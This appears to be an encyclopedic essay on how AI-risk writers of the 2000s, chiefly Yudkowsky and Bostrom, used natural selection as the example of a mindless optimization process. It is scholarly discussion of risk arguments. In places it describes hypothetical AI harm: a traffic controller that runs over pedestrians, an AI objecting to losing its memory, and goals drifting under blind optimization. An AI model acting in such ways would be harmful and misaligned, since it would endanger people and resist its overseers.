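# Natural selection as the example of a mindless optimizer in AI risk writing of the 2000s

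## Natural selection and the idea of an optimization process

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. It has produced eyes, wings and brains without a planner. In the 2000s a small group of writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), above all the American researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, made it their standard example of a process that produces intricate designs without having a mind. They worried that readers pictured an advanced AI as a kind of person, with human motives and scruples, and natural selection was a well-studied case of powerful design by something nothing like a person. They used the term "optimization process" for the wider class that includes natural selection, human engineers and any future AI.

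### How natural selection works

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both discovered natural selection and made it public in 1858, a year before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* appeared. Darwin had in mind a long process with many interconnected causes (Gildenhuys 2024, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Later biologists reduced it to a few conditions. Perhaps the most commonly cited version, according to Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), is Richard Lewontin's, which has three conditions. Members of a species vary in body and behavior. The variation is partly heritable, so offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring. Lewontin held that these conditions are together necessary and sufficient, in a passage reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural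 Selection*.

The 2008 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* adds the requirement that the variation itself must cause the difference in reproduction. This excludes chance changes, which biologists call drift. If lightning strikes a field and happens to kill more dark mice than pale ones, pale mice will leave more offspring that year, but not because of their color. The usual definition of fitness includes the same requirement. Fitness is the *expected* number of offspring left by bearers of a gene or trait, relative to others in the population, and a chance lightning strike does not change that expected number.

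A single generation shows the arithmetic. Take a population of 1,000 in which 100 organisms carry a certain gene and 900 do not, and let carriers leave 3% more offspring. Geneticists call that advantage the selection coefficient, s, so here s = 0.03. To keep the sums simple, let every organism reproduce alone and let non-carriers leave one offspring each on average. The next generation then holds 900 non-carriers and 103 carriers, or 1,003 in all. The gene's frequency has moved from 10% to 0.103/1.003, which is about 10.27%. In general, a gene at frequency p moves in one generation to

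p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps).

A small reproductive advantage compounds over generations. If a gene's carriers start out at 1 for every 9 non-carriers and each generation multiplies that ratio by 1.03, the two groups are equal in number after about 75 generations. Carriers make up nine tenths of the population after about 149, provided that the advantage stays constant and chance plays no part. The gain per generation also depends on how much variation is left. It is about 0.74 percentage points when the gene's frequency is 50%, but only about 0.03 at 99%, because few non-carriers remain to be replaced. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky 2006), a chapter drafted for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, takes from the philosopher Elliott Sober the general point that selection depends on variation and uses it up.

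The same chapter also includes a calculation about complex organs. If an organ needs ten genes, and each is present independently in half the population, only one organism in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, will have all ten. A gene that helps only when nine others are present therefore gives almost no advantage while those others are rare. Complex organs have to evolve incrementally, with each new gene depending on genes that are already common. The finished organ ends up in practically every member of a sexually reproducing species, so robins may differ in how smooth their feathers are, but they all have wings.

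Wings are an adaptation, meaning a trait that exists because it helped its bearers' ancestors reproduce. Because the definition depends only on past effects on reproduction, a trait can be useful today without being an adaptation, or remain an adaptation after it stops being useful.

### Paley's watch, Darwin's answer and two later books

Before Darwin, the fit between an animal's body and its way of life was the best evidence for a creator. The theologian William Paley argued that someone who found a watch on the ground would infer a watchmaker, because its parts work together to tell the time and parts thrown together at random would not. A rabbit's legs are at least as well arranged for running, and a fox's jaws for tearing, so Paley concluded that animals had a maker too.

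Darwin could agree that chance alone never produces a rabbit, but his mechanism removed the assumption that the only alternative is a mind. Variation may arise without regard to what an organism needs, but which variants multiply depends on what they do, and over many generations this can fill a species with parts that look designed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), this was the first and only scientific alternative to the argument from design. In the blog post *An Alien God* (2007), which presents evolution as a designer without goodwill, Yudkowsky gave Paley's side more credit than many of Darwin's admirers do. He judged that the theologians had come closer to the truth than the people who thought mice arose spontaneously from straw, because the theologians at least saw that the order needed an explanation.

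Two books on evolution influenced much of what these writers later said. The first, *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), by the American biologist George Williams, taught them to ask whose reproduction a trait serves. According to Yudkowsky, early biologists often tried to predict the results of evolution by imagining what they would do in its place, and Williams helped start the systematic correction of the resulting errors in the late 1960s. Williams used the rattlesnake as an example. A gene for a better rattle becomes more common only if the rattle leads to more copies of that gene. Many people suppose that the rattle exists to warn them, but warning a hiker doesn't spread the gene unless the snake benefits too. Large animals may learn not to step on snakes that rattle, and Williams also thought that a conspicuous tail might draw an attacker's bite away from the head. Both effects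 would benefit the snake. Calling a gene "helpful" explains its spread only if one says whom it helps.

The British biologist Richard Dawkins answered the objection that the result was still too improbable. The title of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) reverses Paley's image, and the book's central contrast is between single-step selection, which has to produce a whole design at once, and cumulative selection, which keeps each small improvement and builds on it. Suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches, and so 2²⁰ possible settings. A burglar who tries whole settings at random should expect to need about a million attempts. But if the door opens slightly wider for every correct switch, the burglar can flip the switches one at a time, undoing any flip that doesn't help, and get in after trying each switch once. This works only because a half-right setting does better than a wrong one. Biology has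 a similar restriction, since the intermediate forms must also survive and reproduce.

### What the writers meant by an optimization process

An optimization process, in the usage of the 2000s, is anything that reliably produces outcomes ranking high on some criterion, whether or not it has a mind. The clearest statement comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, where he also proposed a way to measure it. List all the possible outcomes and rank them by the criterion. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process reached, and divide by the total. The result is the probability that a blind draw would have done as well. Turn the fraction upside down, take the logarithm to base 2, and the answer is the optimization power in bits:

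power = log₂(N / n),

where N is the number of possible outcomes and n the number at least as good as the actual one. Opening the lock with the 20 switches takes 20 bits, since one setting in about a million will do.

His example was a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms would have wheels, so the Corolla is one of a tiny fraction that do. It is also far from the best car the atoms could form, which shows that a thing can be highly optimized without being optimal. This matters for biology, where clumsy designs are common. The post opens with Dawkins's remark that there are "vastly more ways of being dead" than of being alive, which applies the same idea to organisms.

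For natural selection, the criterion is fitness. The ranking consists only of some variants leaving more offspring than others, and nobody holds it in mind. Yudkowsky reported that when he explained the idea to general audiences, someone usually objected that he was repeating the creationists, who say that atoms shaken in a box will never form a rabbit. He replied that the creationists are right about the box but leave out natural selection, which retains chance mutations for reasons other than chance and so accumulates complexity over billions of years.

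The economist Robin Hanson objected to this definition in a comment under the post: with enough freedom to choose the criterion, any behavior counts as optimizing something. A stone at the bottom of a hill, for example, could be said to have achieved the goal of being there. Yudkowsky answered that assuming a goal is justified only if it helps predict events in advance. Someone who plays chess against the computer Deep Blue cannot foresee its moves but can foresee that it will win. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he added that nobody needs to say a coin "wants" to land heads if it always does, because the regularity alone predicts just as much. Natural selection passes this test because a biologist who cannot say which mutations will turn up among rabbits can still say with some confidence that a long history of predation by foxes will leave rabbits that are good at escaping.

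The answer is fair, but it makes the test depend partly on what the observer knows, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. An observer who could track every gene and every death would not need to talk about goals. Someone who calls natural selection an optimization process is therefore recommending a way to predict its results, not attributing a hidden purpose to nature. The description can also fail. If one version of a gene displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first, the versions have no consistent ranking, and Yudkowsky accepted that a population going through this cycle is not optimizing anything. The definition leaves open whether selection maximizes some quantity in ordinary cases.

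A reader of the post objected that the measure ignores time and resources, so the most powerful method is usually to try every possibility in turn. Yudkowsky proposed separating optimization power from intelligence. Power is how small a target the process hits, and intelligence is roughly that power divided by the resources used. By these definitions, natural selection is powerful but unintelligent. No engineer could build a butterfly, but producing one took a global ecosystem and an immense amount of time, and engineers work with vastly less of both.

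This separation is why the term suited writers on AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what goals an advanced AI should have, Yudkowsky remarked that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for such a system than "Artificial Intelligence". The word "intelligence" brings human associations and invites the objection that a machine is not *really* intelligent. Yudkowsky thought the objection beside the point, since a system that effectively steers the world toward a bad outcome does the same damage whatever it is called. His 2006 chapter places all human minds in a tiny circle, inside a somewhat larger circle for all biological life, inside a huge region of possible minds. That region lies within the still larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection was his example of an optimization process outside the region of minds.

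### The writers and the AI of their time

Most of this writing came from a small institution and two websites. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023), Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later shifted its focus from creating such systems to the dangers they would pose, though Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone could not say exactly when. Yudkowsky's essays on evolution appeared from 2007 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and the two debated the future of AI there in late 2008. In 2009 the essays moved to LessWrong, a community site that grew out of the blog.

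Writers on AI risk in the 2000s had a different kind of AI in mind from today's. Burden and colleagues describe a decade in which researchers increasingly modeled AI systems as rational agents that act to maximize expected value, and writers on risk reasoned in the same terms. Neural networks, programs loosely inspired by the brain that learn their behavior from examples, had existed for decades, but researchers began scaling them up only in 2012, when better hardware made it possible. Few people in the 2000s expected large trained networks to lead to general intelligence. Yudkowsky openly scorned early researchers for believing that layers of simple units would become intelligent if trained by backpropagation (a procedure for working out how each connection contributed to an error), and he compared their hopes to alchemy.

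He thought, however, that researchers could succeed despite their ignorance. In the same 2006 chapter, he warned that a project could go wrong if researchers reached AI by piling up algorithms that happened to work, without any deep understanding of the combined system. He compared this to the way natural selection produced the human species.

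## 2001 to 2006: from the origin of human selfishness to a designer without a mind

In his early writing on AI, Yudkowsky used evolution mainly to explain people. In 2001 he argued that human beings are selfish and vengeful because of their ancestry, and that an AI need not be either. By 2006 he was using natural selection itself as an example of a powerful designer without a mind. Both uses rest on the premise that complicated mental machinery exists only where some process has built it. He found this premise mostly hopeful in 2001, but by 2006 he found it mostly alarming.

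### Selfishness as an evolved trait

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) described how to build a Friendly AI, his term for an AI whose goals would be good for humanity. He spent much of this near-book-length text looking for features unique to human thought that people wrongly expect in every mind. This mistake is anthropomorphism, predicting a non-human process by asking what a human would do in its place. He traced the habit to evolution, arguing that the only intelligent beings our ancestors met were other humans, so our instincts for dealing with minds work only on human minds, and people get no warning when those instincts stop working.

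Yudkowsky's longest example is retaliation. When a person is punched in the nose, their adrenaline rises and their fists clench before they think. An AI without that instinct, he supposed, might merely register that a fist had hit its nose and decide to stand somewhere else next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary. To arrive at the idea of hitting back, it would have to work out that the human meant to do damage, and to damage *it* rather than its memory chips or the traffic it was managing. It would also have to understand that two parties can oppose each other as chess players do, and that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Yudkowsky thought it would take genius to invent all this from nothing.

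He allowed that an AI might punch back when attacked even without an evolved instinct to do so. If it had read the archives of the internet, it would have met thousands or even millions of hints that humans punch back, and a fairly stupid system might copy that response from human literature. But it might just as easily try to strangle the attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more, because it would lack the other instincts that keep a human response in proportion.

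Yudkowsky argued that people have a retaliation instinct because it evolved long before general intelligence, when there was nothing to reason with. Genes also cannot store an argument. A reflex can evolve piece by piece, since part of one may already be useful, but abstract knowledge cannot. The brain also gains a lot from ready-made responses because it has time for very few steps in sequence. Yudkowsky estimated that its hundred trillion synapses run at about 200 steps a second, while a two-gigahertz processor takes steps in sequence ten million times faster. He estimated that an AI that replaced its reasoning about retaliation with an instinct would respond 0.01% faster, or perhaps 1%, and would lose the ability to hold back when retaliating would damage its own goals. He argued this at length because people kept telling him that an AI would notice that some human drive was useful and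 give itself that drive.

He treated selfishness in the same way, and far more depended on it. By selfishness he meant any system of goals that centers on whoever has them, which covers much more than greed. He wrote that selection had acted mainly on individuals ever since life consisted of competing chemical blobs. Kindness to children, relatives and trading partners could also evolve, but only because it improved the kind individual's own reproductive prospects. People therefore have much the same goals, except that each person's goals center on that person.

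The fact that people value the whole person, which is what reproduces, supports this explanation. If a mind came to value itself merely because it can think about itself, one would expect a goal system to value the goal system. Yudkowsky concluded that selfishness is something added to a mind, so the builders of a Friendly AI could leave it out and would not have to suppress it. He called this difference the foundation stone of Friendly AI because he thought it hopeless to keep a selfish superhuman mind in check.

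He treated pain and pleasure similarly. Pain is useful to an animal without general intelligence because it discourages whatever led to the injury. An AI that slipped on a banana peel could work out which habit of attention had caused the fall and deliberately correct it. People who object that any superintelligence must seek its own pleasure, he argued, mistake an old biological mechanism for a requirement of all minds.

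This is a good argument against expecting a machine to resent or envy people because people resent and envy each other, but it does not show that the machine would be harmless. Yudkowsky's imaginary traffic controller needs at least 512 gigabytes of memory to model traffic, so it would have reason to object to losing them, as a selfish machine would. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) later derived several such drives for goal-seeking systems of any design, without assuming an evolutionary history. Yudkowsky also imagined a traffic controller that runs over pedestrians to speed up the cars because it has no notion that this is bad. By the same argument, builders would have to add concern for pedestrians, just as they would have to add selfishness.

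*Creating Friendly AI* already describes evolution as a process without foresight. In its parable about blobs that evolve arithmetic, the blobs' reflexes change one at a time over many generations. A single general mechanism would need to mutate only once, but genes cannot plan for it. Yudkowsky added that "evolutionary advantage" is shorthand for a history of individual lives and matings, which a trait's usefulness today cannot have affected. In 2001, however, this was background to his account of human psychology, and he had not yet made natural selection a model of what an AI might be like.

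### A more accurate name, and a dangerous method

The thought experiments of 2001 still present the AI as an odd kind of person and quote its puzzled thoughts. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* moves away from this picture. It proposes that a Friendly AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. In the essay, Yudkowsky prefers the name "Really Powerful Optimization Process", which leaves open whether the system has thoughts.

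The essay still uses evolution to explain a human failing. Yudkowsky warned that people should be slow to act on what they think a friend would want on reflection, partly because humans evolved too strong a tendency to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. But the essay also includes evolution among the ways to build an AI that wipes out the human species. One such way is to let a system modify itself by a method that works by chance and has no fixed target. Yudkowsky's example is directed evolution, in which programmers vary their programs and keep the ones that do best, much as breeders do with animals.

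He complained that such a system may keep improving while its goals drift. The 2001 argument gives another reason to worry. If evolved goal systems are self-centered, programmers who breed an AI through competition may give up the advantage he had called the foundation stone. That would depend on what the competition rewards, since a breeder, unlike natural selection, can choose which individuals reproduce.

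The essay also describes a cruder approach, in which researchers look for a few techniques that work and tack them together until the result can improve itself, without necessarily understanding why it works. Yudkowsky expected growing computing power to make this approach easier every year but not to help at all with making an AI friendly.

### From ten genes to anthropomorphism

Yudkowsky made his fullest use of natural selection in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He drafted it in 2006, and it was published in 2008 as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Cirkovic edited for Oxford University Press. The chapter opens with the claim that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Yudkowsky borrowed a remark by the biologist Jacques Monod, who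 found it curious that everybody thinks he understands evolution.

The calculation about ten genes, by which only one organism in 1,024 has the complete organ while each gene stands at 50%, comes first because it explains why human beings are so alike. To see the effect on selection, suppose that the tenth gene gives its bearers 3% more offspring when the other nine are present and does nothing otherwise. Only one bearer in 512 has the other nine, so the gene's average advantage is 0.03/512, or about 0.006%. In general, if a gene needs k partners and each partner has frequency q, its average advantage is

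s × qᵏ,

where s is the advantage in a complete set. With the nine partners at 90% each, the average advantage rises to about 1.2%, and at 99% each to about 2.7%.

With sexual reproduction, the rare organism that has all ten genes is unlikely to pass them all on. In a simple model, each offspring is equally likely to inherit its version of each gene from either parent, and the mate is an ordinary member of the same population. Each of the ten genes then reaches a given offspring with probability 3/4, and all ten arrive together with probability (3/4)¹⁰, about 6%. The combination breaks up almost as soon as it forms, which leaves only the gradual route, at the end of which every robin has wings.

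Yudkowsky took this argument from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who applied it to minds. An emotion such as fear also depends on many parts that work together, so people everywhere should share it. In the chapter he cited evidence that joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise occur in every known culture, with the same facial expressions. The calculation limits how much the machinery can differ between people, but its settings can still vary, so one person may anger far more easily than another. The evidence about facial expressions is less settled than the calculation, and the review he cited for it includes the phrase "An old controversy" in its subtitle.

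People easily overlook what all humans share. Anthropologists don't report that a tribe breathes air and tells stories, for example. Every powerful intelligence in the ancestral environment was human, so people evolved to predict others by imagining themselves in the other's place. This works because both people have the same mental machinery. When the machinery differs, the method still produces an answer, and nothing in the answer shows that it is worthless. According to Yudkowsky, Paley made this mistake.

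The chapter's experimental evidence comes from a 1996 study by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their subjects said they firmly believed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. But when they retold or answered questions about stories in which God saves people from drowning, they described God as being in one place and doing one task after another. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimeter of the Earth. They humanized the computer too, though significantly less than the first group had humanized God. Yudkowsky inferred that people who sincerely believe an AI is unlike a human will still picture it as human. The study supports this inference for location and attention, but it did not test motives, so it cannot show how strongly people expect a machine to share human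 kindness or spite.

To show how people misjudge a machine's motives, he used the covers of old science fiction magazines, on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist saw attractiveness as a property of the woman and forgot that it depends on who is looking. He probably never considered whether an insect would find her attractive. The physicist E. T. Jaynes called this kind of error the mind projection fallacy. Someone who finds mercy obviously reasonable can make the same mistake by assuming that a machine would too.

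Yudkowsky recommended studying evolutionary biology as a cure, preferably with the mathematics. Experts had guessed wrong about natural selection, a non-human process, and later found out why. No advanced AI existed from which to learn the same lesson.

### What the map of possible minds can show

Living things resemble each other partly because they inherit parts that can no longer change. Homeotic genes, which direct the layout of an embryo's body, control so many other genes that a mutation in just one homeotic gene can produce a fruit fly embryo with no head. Many homeotic genes are the same in flies and humans. ATP synthase, an enzyme that cells use to store energy, has hardly changed in two billion years, and people share it with plants. Two AI designs may have no common ancestor, so Yudkowsky suggested that they might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

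This is the reasoning behind his map of possible minds, in which humans occupy a tiny circle. The map is loose about biological life, since its circle for all living things counts petunias as minds. It is more careful about natural selection, which it places outside the region of minds, among the other optimization processes. A process in that position is neither friendly nor hostile. Natural selection has produced both parental care and parasites, without goodwill or malice toward the animals concerned.

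Yudkowsky concluded that the enormous space of possibilities rules out anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning. The map supports this if it means that the word "AI" alone doesn't tell anyone what a system will do. But readers can easily take away the stronger claim that an actual AI will probably be very unlike a human, which the map does not establish. The number of possible designs does not determine which ones engineers will build, and engineers do not choose designs at random. Similarly, almost every possible sequence of letters is gibberish, but almost every printed book is readable because authors do not choose letters at random.

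Yudkowsky makes the same point in his own remarks on engineering, where one design can merit great confidence even though the space of possible designs is vast. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program carries out a given function, even one as simple as multiplication. Engineers nevertheless build chips that multiply reliably, because they use designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer cannot say whether an arbitrary structure will carry 30-ton vehicles, but only needs to design one bridge that will, with a margin for safety.

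The philosopher Colin Allen (2012) took the objection further in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later piece that begins in the same way as the chapter. Allen agreed that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny fraction of the possible designs, but he added that both work by modifying what they inherit. Engineers start from existing platforms and repeatedly test and refine them, so judging the risk requires knowing which paths they are on. An AI that reasons by explicit rules may fail differently from one that learns from the bottom up, and a descendant of self-driving cars may be dangerous in different ways from a descendant of military robots. Allen's point also weakens the comparison with the petunia, because two AI systems that descend from the same earlier products could have much in common.

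Yudkowsky can accept all of this and still put the burden of proof on whoever predicts that an AI will be friendly, because that person is making a claim about a particular system and should be able to say what makes it true. A human stranger's decency can be explained by machinery that evolution built and upbringing shaped, and an engineer's calculations give reason to trust a bridge. If an AI's builders can offer neither kind of support, they have no reason to be confident that it will be friendly, however intelligent it is. Yudkowsky wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly in itself, provided the builders know that they do not know.

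This reply is convincing when the decision is whether to switch a system on, because the people who want to switch it on are the ones who need it to be safe. It is weaker as an argument that disaster is likely. A forecast that an AI will destroy humanity is also a claim about a particular system, and the wide range of possible systems supports that forecast no more than it supports the hopeful one.

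### Working algorithms that nobody understands

The warning about accretion, in which researchers pile up working algorithms much as natural selection piled up mutations, makes the 2004 remark about blind probing more specific. Yudkowsky had in mind the early neural network enthusiasts, who expected their programs to be intelligent but could not say how. If their successors do get intelligence this way and are just as vague about friendliness, they will believe that the system is friendly without clearly understanding what processes would make it so, or even what they mean by "friendly".

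In AI research, as in natural selection, accretion favors whatever passes the test in use. If researchers keep each part that improves performance, performance will improve, and the system's goals will be whatever the surviving parts happen to produce. The argument about ten genes suggests that a complicated disposition such as human kindness is unlikely to turn up as a by-product. But researchers, unlike natural selection, can notice bad conduct, decide that it matters and add a test for it. Human evolution is evidence that accretion can produce general intelligence without anyone understanding the result, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when someone is watching and can change the test.

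### Bostrom's alternative: selection that has not stopped

In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection's role ended before anyone built an AI. He used it to explain human nature and to draw a lesson about prediction. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) treated selection as a force that would continue to act and might remove what people value. He mentioned self-improving AI with badly chosen goals as one way the human world could end suddenly, but examined a gradual ending instead.

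Bostrom argued against the "Panglossian view", which holds that evolution has led from simple cells to conscious, reasoning beings and so will probably continue in a good direction. First, past progress may have been luck, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligent life evolved. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, any observers on the rest would see an unbroken record of success in their own past. Second, even if past progress was nearly inevitable, the conditions that favored minds like ours may not last.

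Two scenarios illustrate how they could change. In both, people learn to copy human minds into computers, where the copies, called uploads, can duplicate themselves. In one scenario, uploads find it efficient to hire specialized modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves are less efficient and lose out. The result could be a rich and technically brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers remain conscious, but those who spend time on humor, love, art or games fall behind those who do only repetitive work.

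Bostrom argued that present-day comfort is a poor guide here because humans have not adapted to their current environment. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm constantly, but very few men want to. Human reproduction is also slow, whereas uploads could double their numbers in days or less. If one upload in a million cared only about making copies, and this type gained 1% on the others in each generation, it would make up half the population after about 1,390 generations. That would take nearly 35,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but less than four years with one generation a day.

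Bostrom doubted that play and art would survive as displays of ability comparable to the peacock's tail. Many such displays serve to attract mates, which uploads would not need. Uploads might also prove their qualities more efficiently by letting an auditor inspect them, just as lenders today prefer bank statements to expensive watches as proof of wealth.

Since selection depends on variation, one defense is to prevent dangerous variants from arising. Bostrom thought advanced technology could nearly eliminate copying errors, but new variants would still come from learning, upgrades and unexpected combinations of modules. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to multiply. He preferred to change which traits succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that enjoy their lives. A single country could not sustain this, because rivals that cared only about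 output would overtake it. He concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could do it.

Bostrom said there was no strong reason either for or against assuming that future competition would favor such outcomes. His argument still qualifies the hope of 2001. An AI that starts without selfishness can acquire something like it later if many slightly different copies compete and the ones that look after their own spread leave more copies behind. One possible form of singleton he listed was a benevolent and overwhelmingly powerful superintelligent machine, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted to build.

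## "An Alien God" (November 2007): design without goodwill

Yudkowsky published *An Alien God* on Overcoming Bias on 2 November 2007. His 2006 chapter had used natural selection to make a point about AI, but the essay is about natural selection itself and never mentions AI. He returned to Paley's problem and asked what sort of designer a person would infer from the animals that exist.

### From conflicting designs to gene frequencies

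Like Paley, the essay begins with the observation that living things look designed. But anyone who looks beyond favorite examples finds designs that work against each other. Foxes seem built to catch rabbits, which seem built to escape them. Yudkowsky remarked that he would not design a toaster with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it out. The evidence therefore fits many rival gods better than a single one. He wondered whether anyone had noticed this before, and a reader replied that the philosopher David Hume had, though not entirely seriously, in his *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*.

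Another reader pointed out that toasters do contain a part that cuts off the current, the thermostatic switch. Yudkowsky answered that when the switch opens, the power circuits don't try to reroute electricity to the coils. The distinction is fair, because the coils and the switch both help make toast without burning it, while no outcome of a chase between a fox and a rabbit serves both animals.

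Many designs are also cruel. Ichneumon wasps paralyze caterpillars with a sting so that their larvae can eat the prey alive. Yudkowsky quoted Darwin, who wrote to the American botanist Asa Gray on 22 May 1860 that he could not persuade himself that a kind and all-powerful God had deliberately created these wasps. The essay leaves out the letter's continuation, in which Darwin could not be content to conclude that everything results from "brute force" either. He leaned toward the view that the laws of nature were designed and the details left to chance, though this did not satisfy him at all. When he wrote to Gray again on 3 July 1860, he still could not believe that human aspirations came from blind force. Yudkowsky's conclusion goes further than that of Darwin, who took the wasps as evidence against deliberate design in the details but left open whether anyone had designed the laws.

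Yudkowsky worried that people who say "evolution did it" often keep the old idea under a new name. His example was Storm, a character in the *X-Men* films whose power to throw lightning bolts comes from a single mutation. This treats evolution as able to produce any purposeful design. A theory is informative because of what it rules out, and he argued that evolutionary biology would be worthless if it could explain a toaster as easily as a tree.

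A gene spreads only through its effect on its own copying, and nobody outside the process picks the good genes. Yudkowsky called this imaginary chooser the "Evolution Fairy". Natural selection can still produce generosity, through the same kind of cause that produced the wasp's treatment of the caterpillar. In one of his examples, a gene causes an animal to give up one unit of resources so that its brother gains three. The brother has an even chance of carrying the same gene by descent, so copies of the gene gain 1.5 units on average for each unit they lose, and the gene can spread.

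### Nobody to persuade

Old elephants starve to death after their last set of teeth wears out. Yudkowsky asked what evolution would lose by letting them die at once, or by giving them pleasant dreams first. It would lose nothing, because they will not reproduce again. The wasp's reproductive fitness, too, would hardly suffer if it anesthetized the caterpillar as well as paralyzing it. In a dispute between people, someone asking for such a small kindness could easily persuade the other side. In *An Alien God* the plea breaks off in mid-sentence because evolution has no mind to persuade.

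The formula for gene frequencies shows why the low price makes no difference. If a gene has no effect on reproduction, s is zero, and

p′ = p(1 + 0) / (1 + 0 × p) = p.

A gene that eased an elephant's last days would become more or less common only by chance, however much suffering it prevented. Chance might make one such gene common, but a mechanism that detects when an elephant is starving to death and gives it pleasant dreams would presumably need many genes working together. Selection produces such a mechanism only when the steps toward it improve reproduction.

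Yudkowsky also explained why people find this hard to accept. People often decide what they want by one method and justify it by another, so they imagine that evolution works the same way. In their picture, an advocate for elephants works out what would be best for them and presents it to an overseer, who cares only about reproduction but will approve any kindness that doesn't harm it. Natural selection has no advocate or overseer. Amateur biologists who reason this way make wrong predictions because they start with the design they would like and then look for a reproductive benefit to support it.

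The same test separates indifference from malice. A malicious designer would cause suffering even where it reduced reproductive fitness, but natural selection removes cruelty that reduces fitness, just as it removes kindness that does. Selection favors the capacity to feel pain because pain helps a young animal avoid injury. An old elephant still has that capacity because there has been no selection pressure for a mechanism that turns it off. Darwin makes a similar point about physical laws in his letter to Gray, where he writes that lightning kills a man, good or bad, because of the complicated action of natural laws.

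The claim that mercy would not reduce genetic fitness depends on the details. If an old elephant still helps its relatives find water, for instance, its death affects how many copies of its genes survive, and a quick death might reduce that number. Even then, natural selection would involve no one who weighs mercy against the loss of those copies.

### The backward retina

In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells are at the back of the retina, and the nerves come out at the front. The nerves must pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Other animals, including octopuses, independently evolved retinas that face the other way. An engineer who noticed the problem could turn the cells around, reroute the nerves and test the finished eye.

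Natural selection can't make this redesign if the halfway stage doesn't work. Suppose the redesign takes two mutations, that either one alone causes blindness, and that both together give an animal 3% more offspring. If each mutation turns up in one birth in a million, both turn up together in one birth in a trillion. Even then, the animal would probably fail to pass on the improvement. If it mates with an ordinary animal and each mutation independently reaches half their young, a quarter of the young inherit both, a quarter inherit neither, and half inherit one and are blind. A couple that raises two young would average only about 0.5 offspring with the better eye, so the new design dwindles.

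Yudkowsky called evolution blind because a variant spreads through its immediate effects, regardless of what could later be built on it. The human appetite for fat and sugar is an example, since it arose when calories were reliably scarce and evolution could not plan for abundance.

A rattlesnake's rattle and a reversed retina would both be useful when complete, but only the rattle has a plausible series of useful steps leading to it. One reader wondered what good the rattle's intermediate stages would have done. Another answered that ordinary snakes often vibrate their tails too, making a quieter buzz. Each slight increase in loudness could therefore have helped.

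The retina is a safer example of natural selection's lack of foresight than of bad design. Its backward arrangement may have advantages, as one reader suggested, and biologists may yet find a gradual way to reverse it that Yudkowsky did not consider. Either way, natural selection cannot make an improvement that would require a long period of worse eyes, even if a person could easily sketch it.

### Many evolutions, and a maker unlike chance

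Yudkowsky wrote that there are as many "evolutions" as there are reproducing populations. Selection changes a gene's share of one population, so a fox gene competes with other versions of that gene in foxes and never with a rabbit gene. Genes that make foxes better at hunting spread among foxes, and genes that make rabbits better at escaping spread among rabbits. Each change alters the other species' surroundings, so both may become faster runners while foxes catch the same proportion of rabbits as before. Because separate processes shape the two species and none balances their interests, they produce a conflict that would be odd in the work of one designer.

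Yudkowsky judged evolution to be closer to a god than to randomness. Selection adds up slight differences in reproduction over millions of years, while pure randomness, which he compared to the snow on a television screen, never accumulates anything.

Yudkowsky listed ways in which evolution resembles the God of theology. It has no body, is present everywhere in nature, is billions of years old, and was made by nobody. Parts of this list are loose, since evolution lacks a body only in the sense that erosion does. The differences matter more to his argument. Evolution has no mind, works against itself, often produces bad designs and, in his words, "isn't nice". It is also slow, and within days he published a calculation of its speed.

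### What Azathoth was for

At the end of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that if evolution were a god, it would be Azathoth rather than Jehovah. Azathoth is the "blind idiot God" of the American horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who burbles at the center of everything to the sound of flutes.

Yudkowsky explained this extravagant comparison in *Evolution As Alien God*, a later reference entry. People can recite that evolution has no mind and still picture a helpful spirit that works to improve each species. They think that rabbits mate to propagate their kind, or wonder whether evolution plans to continue its work by non-biological means. Telling them not to anthropomorphize doesn't help. Yudkowsky therefore suggested that they instead picture the kind of god that would take a million years to invent a complex design, install the retina backward and let elephants starve. Such a god would be very powerful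 and extremely stupid, and would care only about the relative success of genes.

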